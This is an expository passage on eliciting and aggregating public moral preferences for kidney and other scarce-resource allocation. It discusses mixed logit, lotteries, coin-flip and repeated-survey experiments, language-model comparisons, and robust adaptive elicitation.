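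$$L_k(\mu,\Sigma) = \int \prod_{\text{28 pairs}} \frac{e^{w\cdot x_{\text{chosen}}}}{e^{w\cdot x_{\text{chosen}}}+e^{w\cdot x_{\text{other}}}}\; dG(w).$$

One set of weights has to account for all 28 of a person's answers, so the product is again inside the integral. Software can find the best-fitting μ and Σ by maximizing the simulated likelihood.

Freedman calls the noise "type-II" extreme value, but this must be a slip. The likelihood uses the logit formula, which requires type I (Gumbel) noise, not type II (Fréchet). The estimates come from that formula, so the wrong name doesn't affect them.

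Whenever a new patient-donor pair joins the simulated exchange, the algorithm draws a set of weights from the fitted distribution and uses them to score every patient who could receive the donor's kidney. The weights represent the preferences of a random member of the public, not the donor's. The algorithm rescales the scores from each draw to run from 0 to 1, then picks the matching with the highest total score among those of maximum size.

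Like the rescaling in the section on temperature, this assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong. Freedman's formula also adds a noise term to the score of each possible donation, so the rule reproduces people's errors along with their values. A rule meant to represent only their values would leave this term out.

The sum of scores can also produce odd results. Suppose Y's patient has profile 3, Z's has profile 2 and X's has profile 5. The weights drawn for X are 2 for youth, 1 for rare drinking and 0.5 for no cancer, so Y's patient scores 0.86 and Z's scores 0.71. The total also includes the score of X's patient, who receives a kidney in return. If the draw for Y has the same weights as the draw for X, and the draw for Z has weights of 1, 2 and 0.5, X's patient scores 0.43 in an exchange with Y and 0.71 in an exchange with Z. The exchange with Z then has the higher total, even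 though the draw for X favours Y's patient.

| Swap | Score of Y's or Z's patient | Score of X's patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X with Y | 0.86 | 0.43 | 1.29 |
| X with Z | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.43 |

The weights drawn for Z favour X's patient, so Z's patient gets the kidney, even though X's patient would receive one in either case. This can't happen with fixed scores, because X's patient has the same score whoever the donor is. The design therefore adds randomness unrelated to anyone's view of Y and Z.

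### The result and its yardstick

Freedman compared three rules, each in 50 runs of five simulated years. The measure was the rank of the recipient's profile among the eight, from 1 (first) to 8 (last), according to the weights drawn for the donor's pair.

| Rule | Average rank (median of 50 runs) | Patients matched |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 4.06 | about 62% |
| One fixed score per profile | 3.66 | about 62% |
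| Weights drawn for each pair | 3.24 | about 62% |

The fixed scores matched almost every profile 1 patient. Drawing the weights still favoured the popular profiles, but less strongly. Each profile's match rate was between its rates under the other two rules.

Freedman concludes that drawing the weights satisfies people's preferences better. But the rank comes from the same draws that the algorithm uses to choose recipients, while the fixed scores don't depend on those draws. Suppose everyone prefers patient P to patient Q, but a faulty model draws a preference for Q half the time. An algorithm that follows each draw gets a perfect average rank of 1, while a rule that always picks P, as the public would prefer, gets 1.5. Drawing the weights would therefore get a better average rank even if the fitted distribution were wrong.

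A fairer test would compare the chosen recipients with the rankings of people whose answers were not used in the draws. If 70% of people prefer P and 30% prefer Q, always choosing P gives an average rank of 1.3. Following the preference of one randomly chosen person each time gives 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 1.7 = 1.42. No lottery can do better on this measure than always choosing the option with the best average rank.

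The survey already contains the data for such a test. Each respondent compared every pair, so a profile's average position is roughly 1 plus seven times the share of comparisons it lost, which gives 1.4 for profile 1 and 7.6 for profile 8. Drawing the weights gave popular profiles fewer kidneys than the fixed scores did and unpopular profiles more, so that method would probably do worse on this test. The simulation shows that an exchange can follow varied preferences without reducing the number of transplants, but not that people would be more satisfied with the outcome.

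### Representing minorities or keeping one rule

Average satisfaction may be the wrong aim if a fixed rule overrides the same minority every day. Some of the variation in people's answers reflects considered moral views. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) found that some participants prioritized patients who would gain most from a kidney, others prioritized those who needed it most urgently, and some held past irresponsible conduct against a patient. The last group would blame a patient for heavy drinking, while someone concerned with results would consider it only if it made the transplant less likely to succeed. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) notes that averaging people's fitted weights into one model can give such minorities less than their proportional share of influence.

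A separate argument for randomizing is fairness to the patients. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on the philosopher John Broome's idea that everyone who needs a scarce good has a claim to it. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a kidney and another has 49%, always choosing the first gives the second no chance of getting one, although their claims are almost equal. Broome proposed a lottery in which people with stronger claims have better odds.

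A lottery that draws respondents' preferences sets a patient's odds by how many people favour that patient, rather than by how strong the patient's claim is. If everyone agrees that the first patient's claim is slightly stronger, every draw favours that patient and the second gets no chance. Jain and colleagues also reject human inconsistency as a substitute for a deliberate lottery, because nothing makes people's errors and biases match patients' claims. The same objection applies to a noise term fitted to survey answers.

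The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome's lottery because it would be very unfair if someone with a weak claim won against someone with a far stronger one. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest a partial lottery, which gives some places to the people with the strongest claims and holds a weighted draw among those near the cut-off. In their simulations, the expected share of recipients who would benefit fell by less than 5 percentage points when half the places were given out by draw.

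An exchange can also hold a lottery without any moral ranking. Chang and colleagues pick one of the largest matchings at random, setting the odds so that the pair least likely to be matched has as high a chance as possible, then the next least likely, and so on. In the example, Y and Z would each have a 50% chance. Chang and colleagues tested this on 25 pools built from the records of a real exchange, each with 200 pairs and 10 donors who had no patient of their own. Some pairs that ordinary software almost never matched got a chance of about one in five, and the number of transplants did not fall.

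Just shuffling the order in which the software processed its variables and constraints achieved much of the same effect. In a simulation with monthly matching and two-way swaps, both methods cut the average wait of matched pairs from 3.7 months to 3.5. These results also matter for interpreting the baseline in the kidney simulations, the equal-score rule, because giving every profile equal weight doesn't give every pair an equal chance, although Freedman describes the rule as choosing randomly among the largest matchings.

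The main advantage of a fixed rule is that hospitals can publish it and patients can check that it was followed. A patient who loses under it can learn why and challenge the reason. This is harder when the reason is a set of weights drawn months earlier for someone else's donor. Patients could also check a published lottery, but hospitals would have to state the odds.

Two other approaches from voting theory rely less on chance. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes the maximal lottery, which sets the odds so that no other option or lottery would beat it on average in majority comparisons. If three patients beat each other in a cycle by equal margins, each has a one-in-three chance of being chosen. An option that beats every other is always chosen. Profile 1 won 94% of its comparisons against seven rivals, so it must have won at least 57% against each of them. A maximal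 lottery would therefore always choose profile 1.

Proportional rules are designed to give a 30% minority its way in about three decisions out of ten. Many keep track of earlier decisions, so they can do this without a random draw. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) instead looks for a single linear ranking rule that would be proportional over a series of decisions. Such a rule could be both stable and representative, though a patient who loses gains nothing from a group of respondents getting its share of decisions.

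An explicit lottery among patients with similar claims is the best-supported way to give more patients a chance, while a proportional rule represents minority opinions more directly. Drawing weights from a fitted distribution mixes these two aims, and Freedman's version also adds survey noise.

The case for varied answers is stronger for chatbots than for kidney allocation. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair, because any one answer leaves out relevant considerations. A chatbot's user can also ask again, while a patient who misses a kidney may die before another becomes available.

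### Later uses and objections

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave the same 28 comparisons to several language models, now mostly superseded. The models agreed with the 289 people on the top two and bottom two profiles, but many gave drinking more weight than age, whereas people did the opposite. On a separate set of 14 kidney questions, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' answers. A mixed logit fitted to the language models' answers instead of human ones would show too little variation, and drawing weights from it would be almost the same as using one fixed rule.

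Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue against asking people which patient should come first, because such questions confuse means with ends. A respondent may favour the 30-year-old only because they want each kidney to provide as many years of life as possible, and a computer could pursue that goal better than a rule about age could. Respondents also can't foresee how a priority will work across a whole exchange. In the simulation, the effect was concentrated on hard-to-match pairs.

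They instead asked people to compare the overall results of a heart transplant system, including deaths on the waiting list, outcomes after transplant and equity. They combined the answers into one utility function and searched for the policy that maximised it. By that function, current US policy achieves 66% of what would have been possible with hindsight, and theirs achieves 95%. As in Freedman's simulation, the measure favours the new method, because the researchers designed their policy to maximise the same function. However, their policy also does better than current policy on nearly every separate objective, and that result doesn't depend on how people weight the objectives. Their method still has to combine the views of people who disagree. It does so by maximising total welfare, which leaves open how much influence a minority should have.

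## Experiments that offer a coin flip or repeat the question

The 289 people whose answers guided the simulated kidney exchange had to choose one patient in every pair, and they saw each pair only once. In other surveys about hypothetical kidney patients, researchers have let people answer "flip a coin" to see who would rather not choose, and have asked the same people the same questions again to see who changes their answers. They have also interviewed people about their reasons.

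### Forced choices and coin flips compared

McElfresh and colleagues showed two groups 15 pairs of patients, each described by age, drinking and number of child dependents. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also answer "flip a coin". In the table, the majority patient is the one who got more votes in a pair. Both groups had the same majority patient in all 15 pairs.

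| | Majority patient | Other patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice (60 people) | 751 | 149 | not offered |
| Coin allowed (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 |

People chose the coin in 30% of their answers. If they flipped because they were indifferent, each flip should count as half a vote for each patient, since an indifferent person who has to choose will pick either one equally often. The majority patient would then have 581 + 137.5 = 718.5 of the 930 votes, or 77%, compared with 83% under forced choice. Dropping the flips gives 581 of 655, or 89%, which is too high. McElfresh and colleagues reject both ways of counting at the 1% level. Their test treats all the answers as independent although each person gave 15, so the evidence is weaker than that level implies.

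The 275 flips would have to split about 71% to 29% in favour of the majority patient to reproduce the forced-choice result. Many people who choose the coin therefore seem to lean towards one patient and to pick that patient when they have to choose.

McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people sometimes flip a coin even when two patients are not roughly equivalent. Their test doesn't establish this, because someone may slightly prefer one patient but flip because they think the difference is too small to decide who lives. In one of their examples, the patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly choose the lighter drinker when they must choose, but most would rather flip a coin if they can.

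The results for single pairs are more revealing than the totals.

| Pair | Forced choice | Coin allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 to 18 | 40 to 13, with 9 flips |
| 6 | 57 to 3 | 55 to 0, with 7 flips |
| 10 | 54 to 6 | 22 to 5, with 35 flips |

Only 15% of people flipped a coin on pair 4, while 56% did on pair 10, even though pair 4 looks harder under forced choice. When forced to choose, people split 70/30 on pair 4, and nearly everyone leaned the same way on pair 10. Most people had therefore made up their minds about pair 4, although they disagreed with each other. A logit model fitted to the forced answers with β = 1 gives a utility gap of 0.8 for pair 4 and 2.2 for pair 10. Using these gaps to measure how much people cared about the outcome would rank the two pairs in the wrong order.

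### Five models of indecision

McElfresh and colleagues' second study had two groups of 132 people, not counting those who failed attention checks. Each person judged 40 randomly generated pairs of patients, and one group could flip a coin. The researchers turned five possible reasons for flipping into logit models in which flipping is a third response. The models replace utility in the logit formula with a score for each response, and they differ in how they compute the scores. Each model has a threshold λ, and the formula for patient B's score is the formula for A's with the two patients swapped.

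| Reason for flipping | Score of patient A | Score of the coin |
|---|---|---|
| The patients are too similar | $u_A-u_B$ | $\lambda$ |
| The patients are too different | $u_A-u_B$ | $2\lvert u_A-u_B\rvert-\lambda$ |
| Both are undesirable | $u_A$ | $\lambda$ |
| Both are desirable | $u_A$ | $2\min(u_A,u_B)-\lambda$ |
| Neither is better in every respect | A's smallest advantage over B on any attribute | $\lambda$ |

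Suppose both patients have a utility of 0 and λ is 1. The "too similar" and "both undesirable" models then predict a 58% chance of a coin flip. If both patients' utilities rise to 2, the "too similar" model still predicts 58%, because the gap in utility is unchanged, but the "both undesirable" model predicts only 16%. Plain logit with two patients depends only on the gap, so it can't represent a person who flips because neither patient seems to deserve the kidney. The "too different" model has little intuitive appeal, and McElfresh and colleagues included it for completeness.

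The "too similar" model has a second interpretation that matters for allocation. Adding $u_A+u_B$ to all three scores changes no probability, and the scores become

$$2u_A,\qquad 2u_B,\qquad 2\left(\frac{u_A+u_B}{2}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

This is an ordinary logit model with β = 2, in which the coin is worth the average of the two patients plus a bonus of λ/2. The same formula would describe a person who can't decide between two similar patients and a person who likes to give both a chance, so the model can't distinguish them however well it fits.

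### How well the models fit

Of the 132 people who could flip a coin, 26 never did, and McElfresh and colleagues left them out. They fitted every model to 20 answers from each of the other 106 people and tested it on that person's remaining 20. For comparison, they included plain logit, a small neural network, and a model that answers at random. The last column of the table gives each model's median log-likelihood per test answer as a probability.

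| Model | People for whom it was best | Typical probability of a new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Too similar | 29 (27%) | 43% |
| Both desirable | 22 (21%) | 44% |
| Too different | 11 (10%) | 41% |
| Both undesirable | 8 (8%) | 41% |
| Neither better in every respect | 0 | 39% |
| Plain logit | 5 (5%) | 41% |
| Random answers | 1 (1%) | 33% |
| Neural network | 30 (28%) | 32% |

Plain logit was the best model for only 5% of these people, but it was rarely far behind (last column). The typical gap between plain logit and the "too similar" model is 0.05 per answer on the logarithmic scale, or 1 over 20 answers. The better model therefore makes a person's 20 answers only about 2.7 times as probable, which is weak evidence about any individual.

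Luck also affects the counts, because the researchers used the same 20 test answers to pick each person's best model out of eight and as evidence for that choice. According to the paper's text, they picked it using the training answers, but according to the table's caption, they used the test answers. The caption must be right, because the neural network almost memorised its training answers and would otherwise have been the best model for at least half the participants. The network was the best model for more people than any other, although for the typical person it did slightly worse than random guessing.

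McElfresh and colleagues also report that the "too similar" and "too different" models beat plain logit among people who could not flip a coin, with a typical probability of 63% compared with 58%. They take this as a sign that indecision affects forced choices too. A more likely cause is that they allowed each weight to range only from −1 to 1. In these two models, a gap of 1 between the patients' utilities becomes a gap of 2 between their scores, so the models can describe people who choose more consistently than plain logit allows within the same range. This would also explain why two opposite theories of indecision do equally well, since both get the same advantage from the restriction.

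The experiment shows that people sometimes choose the coin flip even when they aren't exactly indifferent between the options, but not which of the five reasons any given person had.

### Language models and the coin

Dickerson and colleagues gave language models 14 of the kidney pairs with the coin-flip option. The models, now superseded, included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of them almost never chose to flip the coin. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped most often, but much less than people did. Replacing the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but every model still rarely declined to choose.

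Raising a model's temperature did not reproduce human hesitation. A higher temperature makes the choice of words more random, which has no particular connection with finding a decision hard. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 nearly always flipped the coin, but much of their output was gibberish. Other models, including Llama 3.3, never flipped it at a temperature of 0 or 2.

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 30 answers from each of the 132 people in the second coin-flip study. The models flipped coins often, and the best predicted 66% of new answers correctly, up from 45%. But more than 60% of their flips were on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the person's flips. Dickerson and colleagues infer that the models hadn't learned when indecision is appropriate.

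These figures would be poor for a model of one person, but they are hard to interpret for a model of a population. Suppose 30% of people choose the coin flip for a certain pair of patients, and a model also chooses it 30% of the time, without using any information about who is answering. The model matches the population's rate exactly, but 70% of its flips will fall on people who chose a patient, and it will miss 70% of people's flips. A better test would compare how often people and models flip on each kind of pair.

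A person's answers do contain information about their other answers. Dickerson and colleagues trained small conventional models on 20 of a person's answers, and these models predicted the person's other 20 answers much better than language models did when given the same 20 answers as examples in their prompt.

### Do people want a lottery?

People who choose a coin flip in a survey don't necessarily want hospitals to hold lotteries. In the 14-country experiment on vaccines for nurses, Thomas and colleagues found that in every country a committee of doctors had more support than a lottery, but support for the lottery varied far more.

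| Country | Agreement with lottery (0–100) | Agreement with doctors (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 62 | 70 |
| China | 61 | 69 |
| United States | 50 | 64 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 66 |
| France | 22 | 54 |
| Chile | 21 | 51 |

In most countries, the most common rating of the lottery was 0. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant in India, China or Uganda. The Ugandan estimate was very imprecise, with a confidence interval for the lottery from 9 to 49. People on the political right gave the lottery a higher average rating (50) than people on the left (28).

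An average rating of 37 across all countries is compatible with coin flips in 30% of answers, because a person can dislike lotteries as a general policy and still flip a coin when two particular patients seem close. Also, the vaccine study offered expert doctors as the other method, whereas people in the kidney study who did not flip had to decide for themselves. McElfresh and colleagues cite research in moral psychology suggesting that people often "do not want to play god" and would rather someone or something else decided, and either a coin or a committee would meet that wish.

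The Dutch experiments on which Thomas and colleagues modeled their own found the opposite mismatch. University students considered two patients who would both die without treatment, with one hospital bed available. Most students said that the patients were equally deserving, and 36% thought a coin flip would be fair, but only 17% chose to use one. The others picked a patient, although many of them had judged the two equally deserving. We therefore can't be sure whether someone sees a difference between two options just from whether they pick one or flip a coin.

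### Asking the same people again

In the repeated survey that supplied the first kidney example, Boerstler and colleagues found that people departed from their usual answer 12–14% of the time on three contested pairs. In a smaller study with 19 people and different attributes, the figure was 10% for the one pair on which participants disagreed substantially. People also change their answers to other moral questions. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8–20% of participants changed their minds about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

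Haste does not seem to be the cause. On the pair from the first example, answers that went against a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for usual answers. Misclicks can't explain much either. After each choice, a window showed which patient was about to get the kidney and let people go back, which they did in fewer than 2% of cases. Consistency depended on whether the differences between the patients pointed in opposite directions and roughly balanced, and the number of differences did not matter much by itself. One uncontroversial pair differed on all five attributes, like the contested pairs, and people still gave their usual answer 99% of the time.

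This is what a random-utility model predicts. A harder question is whether the weights themselves change. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' choices across all possible pairs. Two models of the same person predicted the same choice 80% of the time on average, compared with 73% for models of two different people.

Sixty answers do not determine a model exactly, so models fitted to a consistent person's answers would still sometimes disagree. To measure this, Boerstler and colleagues generated answers from a strict rule that favours the longest wait and settles ties by the other attributes in a fixed order. Models fitted to different sessions of these answers agreed 89% of the time. The researchers take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But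 random errors would also make the fitted models differ, even if a person's weights stayed the same. A fairer baseline would be a simulated person with fixed weights who reverses answers as often as the real participants did.

### Evidence of drift

Keswani and colleagues looked for change over time in a larger group of 404 people, with eight attributes. They argue that changed answers are more than random noise, because changes are more common on difficult pairs and among people who consider more attributes. Neither finding establishes this, because logit noise also causes more reversals on difficult pairs, and a model fitted to erratic answers tends to spread small weights over many attributes, so a careless person can appear to consider many of them.

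Keswani and colleagues' comparison of sessions is better evidence. If weights are fixed and noise is new each time, models from two sessions should agree equally well however much time separates them. They found that agreement fell slightly as the gap grew (a rank correlation of −0.12). People who leave longer gaps may also be less careful, but the researchers found signs of change within individuals too. For the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, a model trained on one session made more errors the further ahead it predicted, in three of four tests. Either changing weights or growing boredom would produce this pattern. Training a model on the last session and testing it on the first would help distinguish them, because boredom would make the early answers easier to predict.

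The 147 people who were stable on both measures changed in a more orderly way, relying on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. People may simplify the task to save effort as they tire, in which case an allocation rule should use their earlier answers. Or they may begin without a settled view and work out what matters to them as they go, in which case the rule should use their later answers. The choices are the same in both cases, so modeling them cannot show which explanation is right.

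The changes in this study also happened within days. Neither study followed people for months, gave them new information, or let them argue with someone, so the results may understate how much moral views can change.

### Interviews about the same choices

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, researchers interviewed 20 people in the United States and asked them to imagine being community members of a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation. The participants discussed three pairs of patients and explained their choices. In one pair, which came from Boerstler and colleagues' survey, one patient had ten years of life and a dependent, and the other had twenty years and no dependents. Twelve participants chose the patient with the dependent.

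People gave different reasons for their answers to this pair. One participant, "in a spot of indecisiveness", chose by the years of life gained. Another thought that the advantages and disadvantages cancelled out and chose the patient who had waited longer. A third chose the patient with the dependent because ten years could be the difference between leaving a child and leaving a young adult, but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A survey would record one vote for the twenty-year patient and two for the other, but not that those two votes had different reasons.

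Most participants said that giving each attribute a priority weight described well how they decided, although they could say only which weights were larger. But their explanations often didn't fit a fixed weighted sum. Half of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules, and some made the weight of one attribute depend on another.

- Some counted waiting time only from about five years, after hearing that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.
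- Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many.
- Some counted dependents only if they were young, or if the patient was.
- Some ignored a difference if it was small, such as two years on the waiting list.
- One gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other ways.

An analyst can build the first three rules into a patient's utility, for example by replacing the number of dependents with a yes-or-no attribute. Each patient's utility still doesn't depend on who the other patient is. The last two rules are harder to build in because they depend on both patients, so the same two years of waiting might decide one comparison and have no effect on another.

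Twenty interviews can't show how common these rules are. People may also explain a choice with a rule they didn't use, and the interviewers noticed that participants often confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. But the explanations show why a weighted sum might fit someone badly even if they never make an error.

### The modeller's reply

A defender of mixed logit can argue that these experiments are mainly evidence against a simple version of the model, in which everyone has the same weights and nobody can decline to choose. The coin-flip data support this argument better than McElfresh and colleagues' conclusions suggest.

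In random-utility models, adding an option never raises another option's share. The two groups in the first study allow a check of this rule, with the coin as the added option. In all 15 pairs, both patients had a smaller share of the answers when the coin was available. This is a weak test, because so many answers went to the coin that neither patient's share had much room to grow. But the data don't contradict a model that treats the coin as a third option with its own utility.

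Differences between people can also explain why neither way of counting the flips worked. If everyone had the same utility gap, dropping the flips from a "too similar" model would leave exactly the forced-choice result. But if λ is 1, half the people have a gap of 2 in favour of patient A, and half have no preference, the second group flips more often. The people who still choose a patient are then disproportionately those who favour A.

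| A's share of the votes | Experiment (majority patient) | Two kinds of people |
|---|---|---|
| Each flip counts as half a vote | 77% | 68% |
| Forced choice | 83% | 74% |
| Flips dropped | 89% | 81% |

The invented population reproduces the order of the three results and, roughly, the distances between them. In this model, the only reasons to flip are that the patients seem similar or that the coin itself has some appeal.

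Random weights can account for the contrast between pairs 4 and 10. A "too similar" model that gives everyone the same weights and matches the results for pair 10 predicts that 66% of people will flip on pair 4, but only 15% did. If 70% of people instead favour one patient in pair 4 by 3 units and the other 30% favour the other patient by 3, the prediction falls to 18%, and the forced-choice result is still 70/30. The model could also include a latent class for the 26 people who never flipped.

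The model can handle changing answers similarly, by drawing a person's weights around a personal average in each session rather than drawing them only once. Two answers from one session would then resemble each other more than two from different sessions, so data from several sessions would let an analyst drop the earlier assumption that weights stay fixed.

### What remains unexplained

Even this flexible model would fail to capture some patterns. One interviewee compared patients on years of life first, and considered dependents only if the patients were close on that. Suppose "close" means within five years, and the interviewee is comparing three patients.

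| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 0 |

A and B are close, so A wins on dependents. B and C are also close, so B wins. A and C differ by eight years, so C wins. The person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would give the same three answers every time.

No random-utility model can reproduce this cycle, because it averages over rankings, and a single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences. The three probabilities can therefore add up to at most 2, while this person's add up to 3. Even if the person gave the opposite answer 14% of the time by mistake, the total would be 2.58, still above 2. To test for such cycles, researchers would have to ask the same people repeatedly about three linked pairs. Boerstler and colleagues mention the assumption that preferences have no cycles, and leave its effect on their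 results to future work.

The group fits in the second coin-flip study also suggest that a weighted sum leaves something out. McElfresh and colleagues trained several models on half the answers of 100 people and tested them on the remaining answers from everyone. A single "too similar" model gave the actual answer a typical probability of 42%, and a mixture of two such models did no better, but a neural network reached 46%. People's answers therefore contain some regularity that neither a coin option nor a second set of weights captured. It could come from thresholds like those in the interviews, but the network's results don't show what it is.

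A model can correctly predict that someone will choose a coin flip or change their answer without explaining why. The apparently random class in the intensive-care survey posed the same problem. A hospital would need to know whether people flip because the patients seem equal, because they want both to have a chance, or because they don't want the responsibility. Only the second reason directly supports a lottery, while the third might support leaving the decision to doctors.

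Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect reasons as well as choices. They also suggest telling people when their answers to a repeated question conflict. Asking for reasons can change the answer, though. While explaining their views, four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds about whether an attribute was relevant. One had said working hours shouldn't matter, then began to count them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six said they were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted more information about the patients, which they thought might change their decision.

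## Elicitation that chooses each question from earlier answers

Most of the surveys described so far used questions that were fixed in advance or drawn at random. In adaptive elicitation, software picks each question based on the earlier answers, so it can skip questions whose answers it can already predict.

Suppose a respondent gives one dependent the same weight as some number of extra years of life, between 0 and 32. The software first asks the respondent to choose between a patient with a dependent and a patient without one who would live 16 years longer. If the respondent chooses the first patient, a dependent must count for more than 16 years, and the next question uses a difference of 24 years. Each answer halves the range, so five questions locate the value to within a year. A fixed list would need 31 questions for the same precision. In the simulations in *Adaptive pairwise preference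 elicitation for decision support* (2026), adapting the questions helped most in large problems with few questions.

Suppose a dependent is really worth 19 years to the respondent, who answers the first question, at 16 years, incorrectly. The software then rules out values of 16 or more. The respondent answers correctly at 8, 12, 14 and 15 years, so the software estimates a value between 15 and 16. Those four answers are all consistent with the wrong estimate, so they don't reveal the mistake. On the fixed list, a wrong answer at 16 would stand out among correct ones at 15, 17 and 18.

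Such slips are common because adaptive software selects close comparisons, where people are least consistent. In the kidney example, the first invented respondent gave a year of life 0.1 points and a dependent 1.9. Under logit with β = 1, that respondent would get the question about 16 years wrong 43% of the time.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) argues that adaptive methods assume stable preferences, a suitable model and limited noise. When simulated people violated these assumptions, adaptive questions sometimes did no better than random ones, or did worse. *MORAL* (2022) reports a more encouraging result. In its simulation, adaptive questions gave slightly more accurate results than random questions answered without noise, even when each adaptive question had a 30% chance of a random answer. But unlike random answers, priorities that drift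 during the interview may push the estimate consistently in one direction.

### Bayesian updating and hard cuts

The damage from a wrong answer depends on how the software uses it. Suppose the software considers two sets of weights equally likely, and the respondent gives an answer that has probability 0.8 under the first set and 0.3 under the second. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first set to

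$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.3} \approx 73\%.$$

A hard cut keeps only the weights that predict the answer, so the software permanently discards the second set, which predicts the opposite answer. If the second set is the right one, the software discards it 30% of the time.

If the software repeats the question and gets the opposite answer, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the first set to 43%. The two answers together have probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under the first set and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 under the second. Hard cuts would have eliminated both sets by this point, because each set conflicts with one of the answers.

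Hard cuts are safe only if people never err, which *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) assumes explicitly. For the repeated kidney pair, people gave their usual answer 86.4% of the time on average. At that rate, someone has only a 23% chance of giving their usual answer to ten such questions in a row.

### Allowing a limited amount of error

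A middle way is to keep all the weights that fit the answers up to a limited error. With a limit of δ per answer, a choice of A over B implies only that

$$w\cdot(x_A-x_B) \ge -\delta.$$

Alternatively, each answer $k$ can have its own error $\varepsilon_k \ge 0$, as long as the errors add up to no more than a budget Γ.

For example, suppose only years of life and dependents matter, both are scaled from 0 to 1, and the respondent's weights on them add up to 1. The respondent answers three questions.

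| First patient's lead on years | Second patient's lead on dependents | Choice | Weight on years if there is no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | First | at least 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | Second | at most 0.40 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | First | at least 0.45 |

No weight fits all three answers exactly. If each answer can have an error of up to 0.1, every weight from 0.40 to 0.50 fits. If the total error is limited to 0.1, only weights from 0.45 to 0.50 fit, because the errors in the first two answers already add up to 0.1 and the third must have none.

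### Planning for the least helpful answer

Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, use a total budget. Their aim is to recommend a good policy, so they don't try to learn every weight precisely. They start with a set of possible weights, such as all non-negative weights that add up to 1. For each possible question $q$, the software considers the least helpful answer $s$, the best policy $x$ to recommend after that answer, and the remaining weights under which that policy does worst. It then asks the question that solves

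$$\max_q\ \min_s\ \max_x\ \min_{w\in W(q,s)}\ w\cdot x,$$

where $W(q,s)$ is the set of weights that still fit after the answer.

Suppose policy P scores 1 on efficiency and 0 on equity, Q scores 0 and 1, and R scores 0.4 on both. Before any questions, R is the safest recommendation, because its utility is 0.4 whatever the weights, while P or Q could have a utility of 0. If the respondent compares P with Q and makes no error, the chosen policy has a utility of at least 0.5. Comparing P with R might leave the guaranteed utility at 0.4, so the software asks about P and Q. With an error budget of 0.1, the guaranteed utility after that question falls to 0.45.

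Vayanos and colleagues' second criterion minimises the largest possible regret, meaning the loss compared with the best policy. If the respondent chooses P over Q without error, P must be the best of the three policies, so recommending it involves no regret even though its guaranteed utility is only 0.5. Planning a whole interview under either criterion is computationally hard, so the software chooses each question as if it were the last.

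Some earlier methods limited the number of wrong answers, which allows a respondent to be wrong about even the easiest question. A budget for the size of the errors allows them mainly on close ones. Vayanos and colleagues suggest the budget

$$\Gamma = 2\sigma\sqrt{K}\,\operatorname{erf}^{-1}(2p-1)$$

for $K$ questions, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each option's utility, $p$ is the intended probability that the budget is large enough, and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function from statistics. This formula lets errors in opposite directions cancel, although the budget adds up their sizes, so $p$ is only approximate. In a long interview of close questions, the total error would grow in proportion to $K$ and eventually exceed a budget that grows with $\sqrt{K}$.

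In simulations, the method's recommendation after ten questions had an average guaranteed utility of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.70 for random questions and 0.73 for the best of four other adaptive methods, which updates its estimates by Bayes' rule. The new method maximises guaranteed utility, so this measure favours it. In the simulated person's true ranking of the policies, where 1 is best, its recommendation had an average rank of 4.3, slightly worse than the Bayesian method's 4.0. The new method did better for the people for whom each method worked worst.

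### Housing in Los Angeles

Vayanos and colleagues designed the method for officials who allocate scarce resources. Los Angeles had more than 66,000 homeless people on any given night, and only 22,769 housing units had become available in the previous year. The recommended rule gives the most supportive housing to people who score highest on a vulnerability questionnaire. An official committee found that Black and White people received housing at equal rates, but Black people returned to homelessness twice as often.

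The researchers generated 25 alternative policies, each a small decision tree that sets a person's chance of receiving each kind of help. They described each policy by 17 attributes, including the share of people still housed after a year, the simplicity of the rule, and results by race, gender and age. They estimated these results from records of 22,165 adults in several US communities. The estimates assume that the records contain everything that affected both who received help and how they fared.

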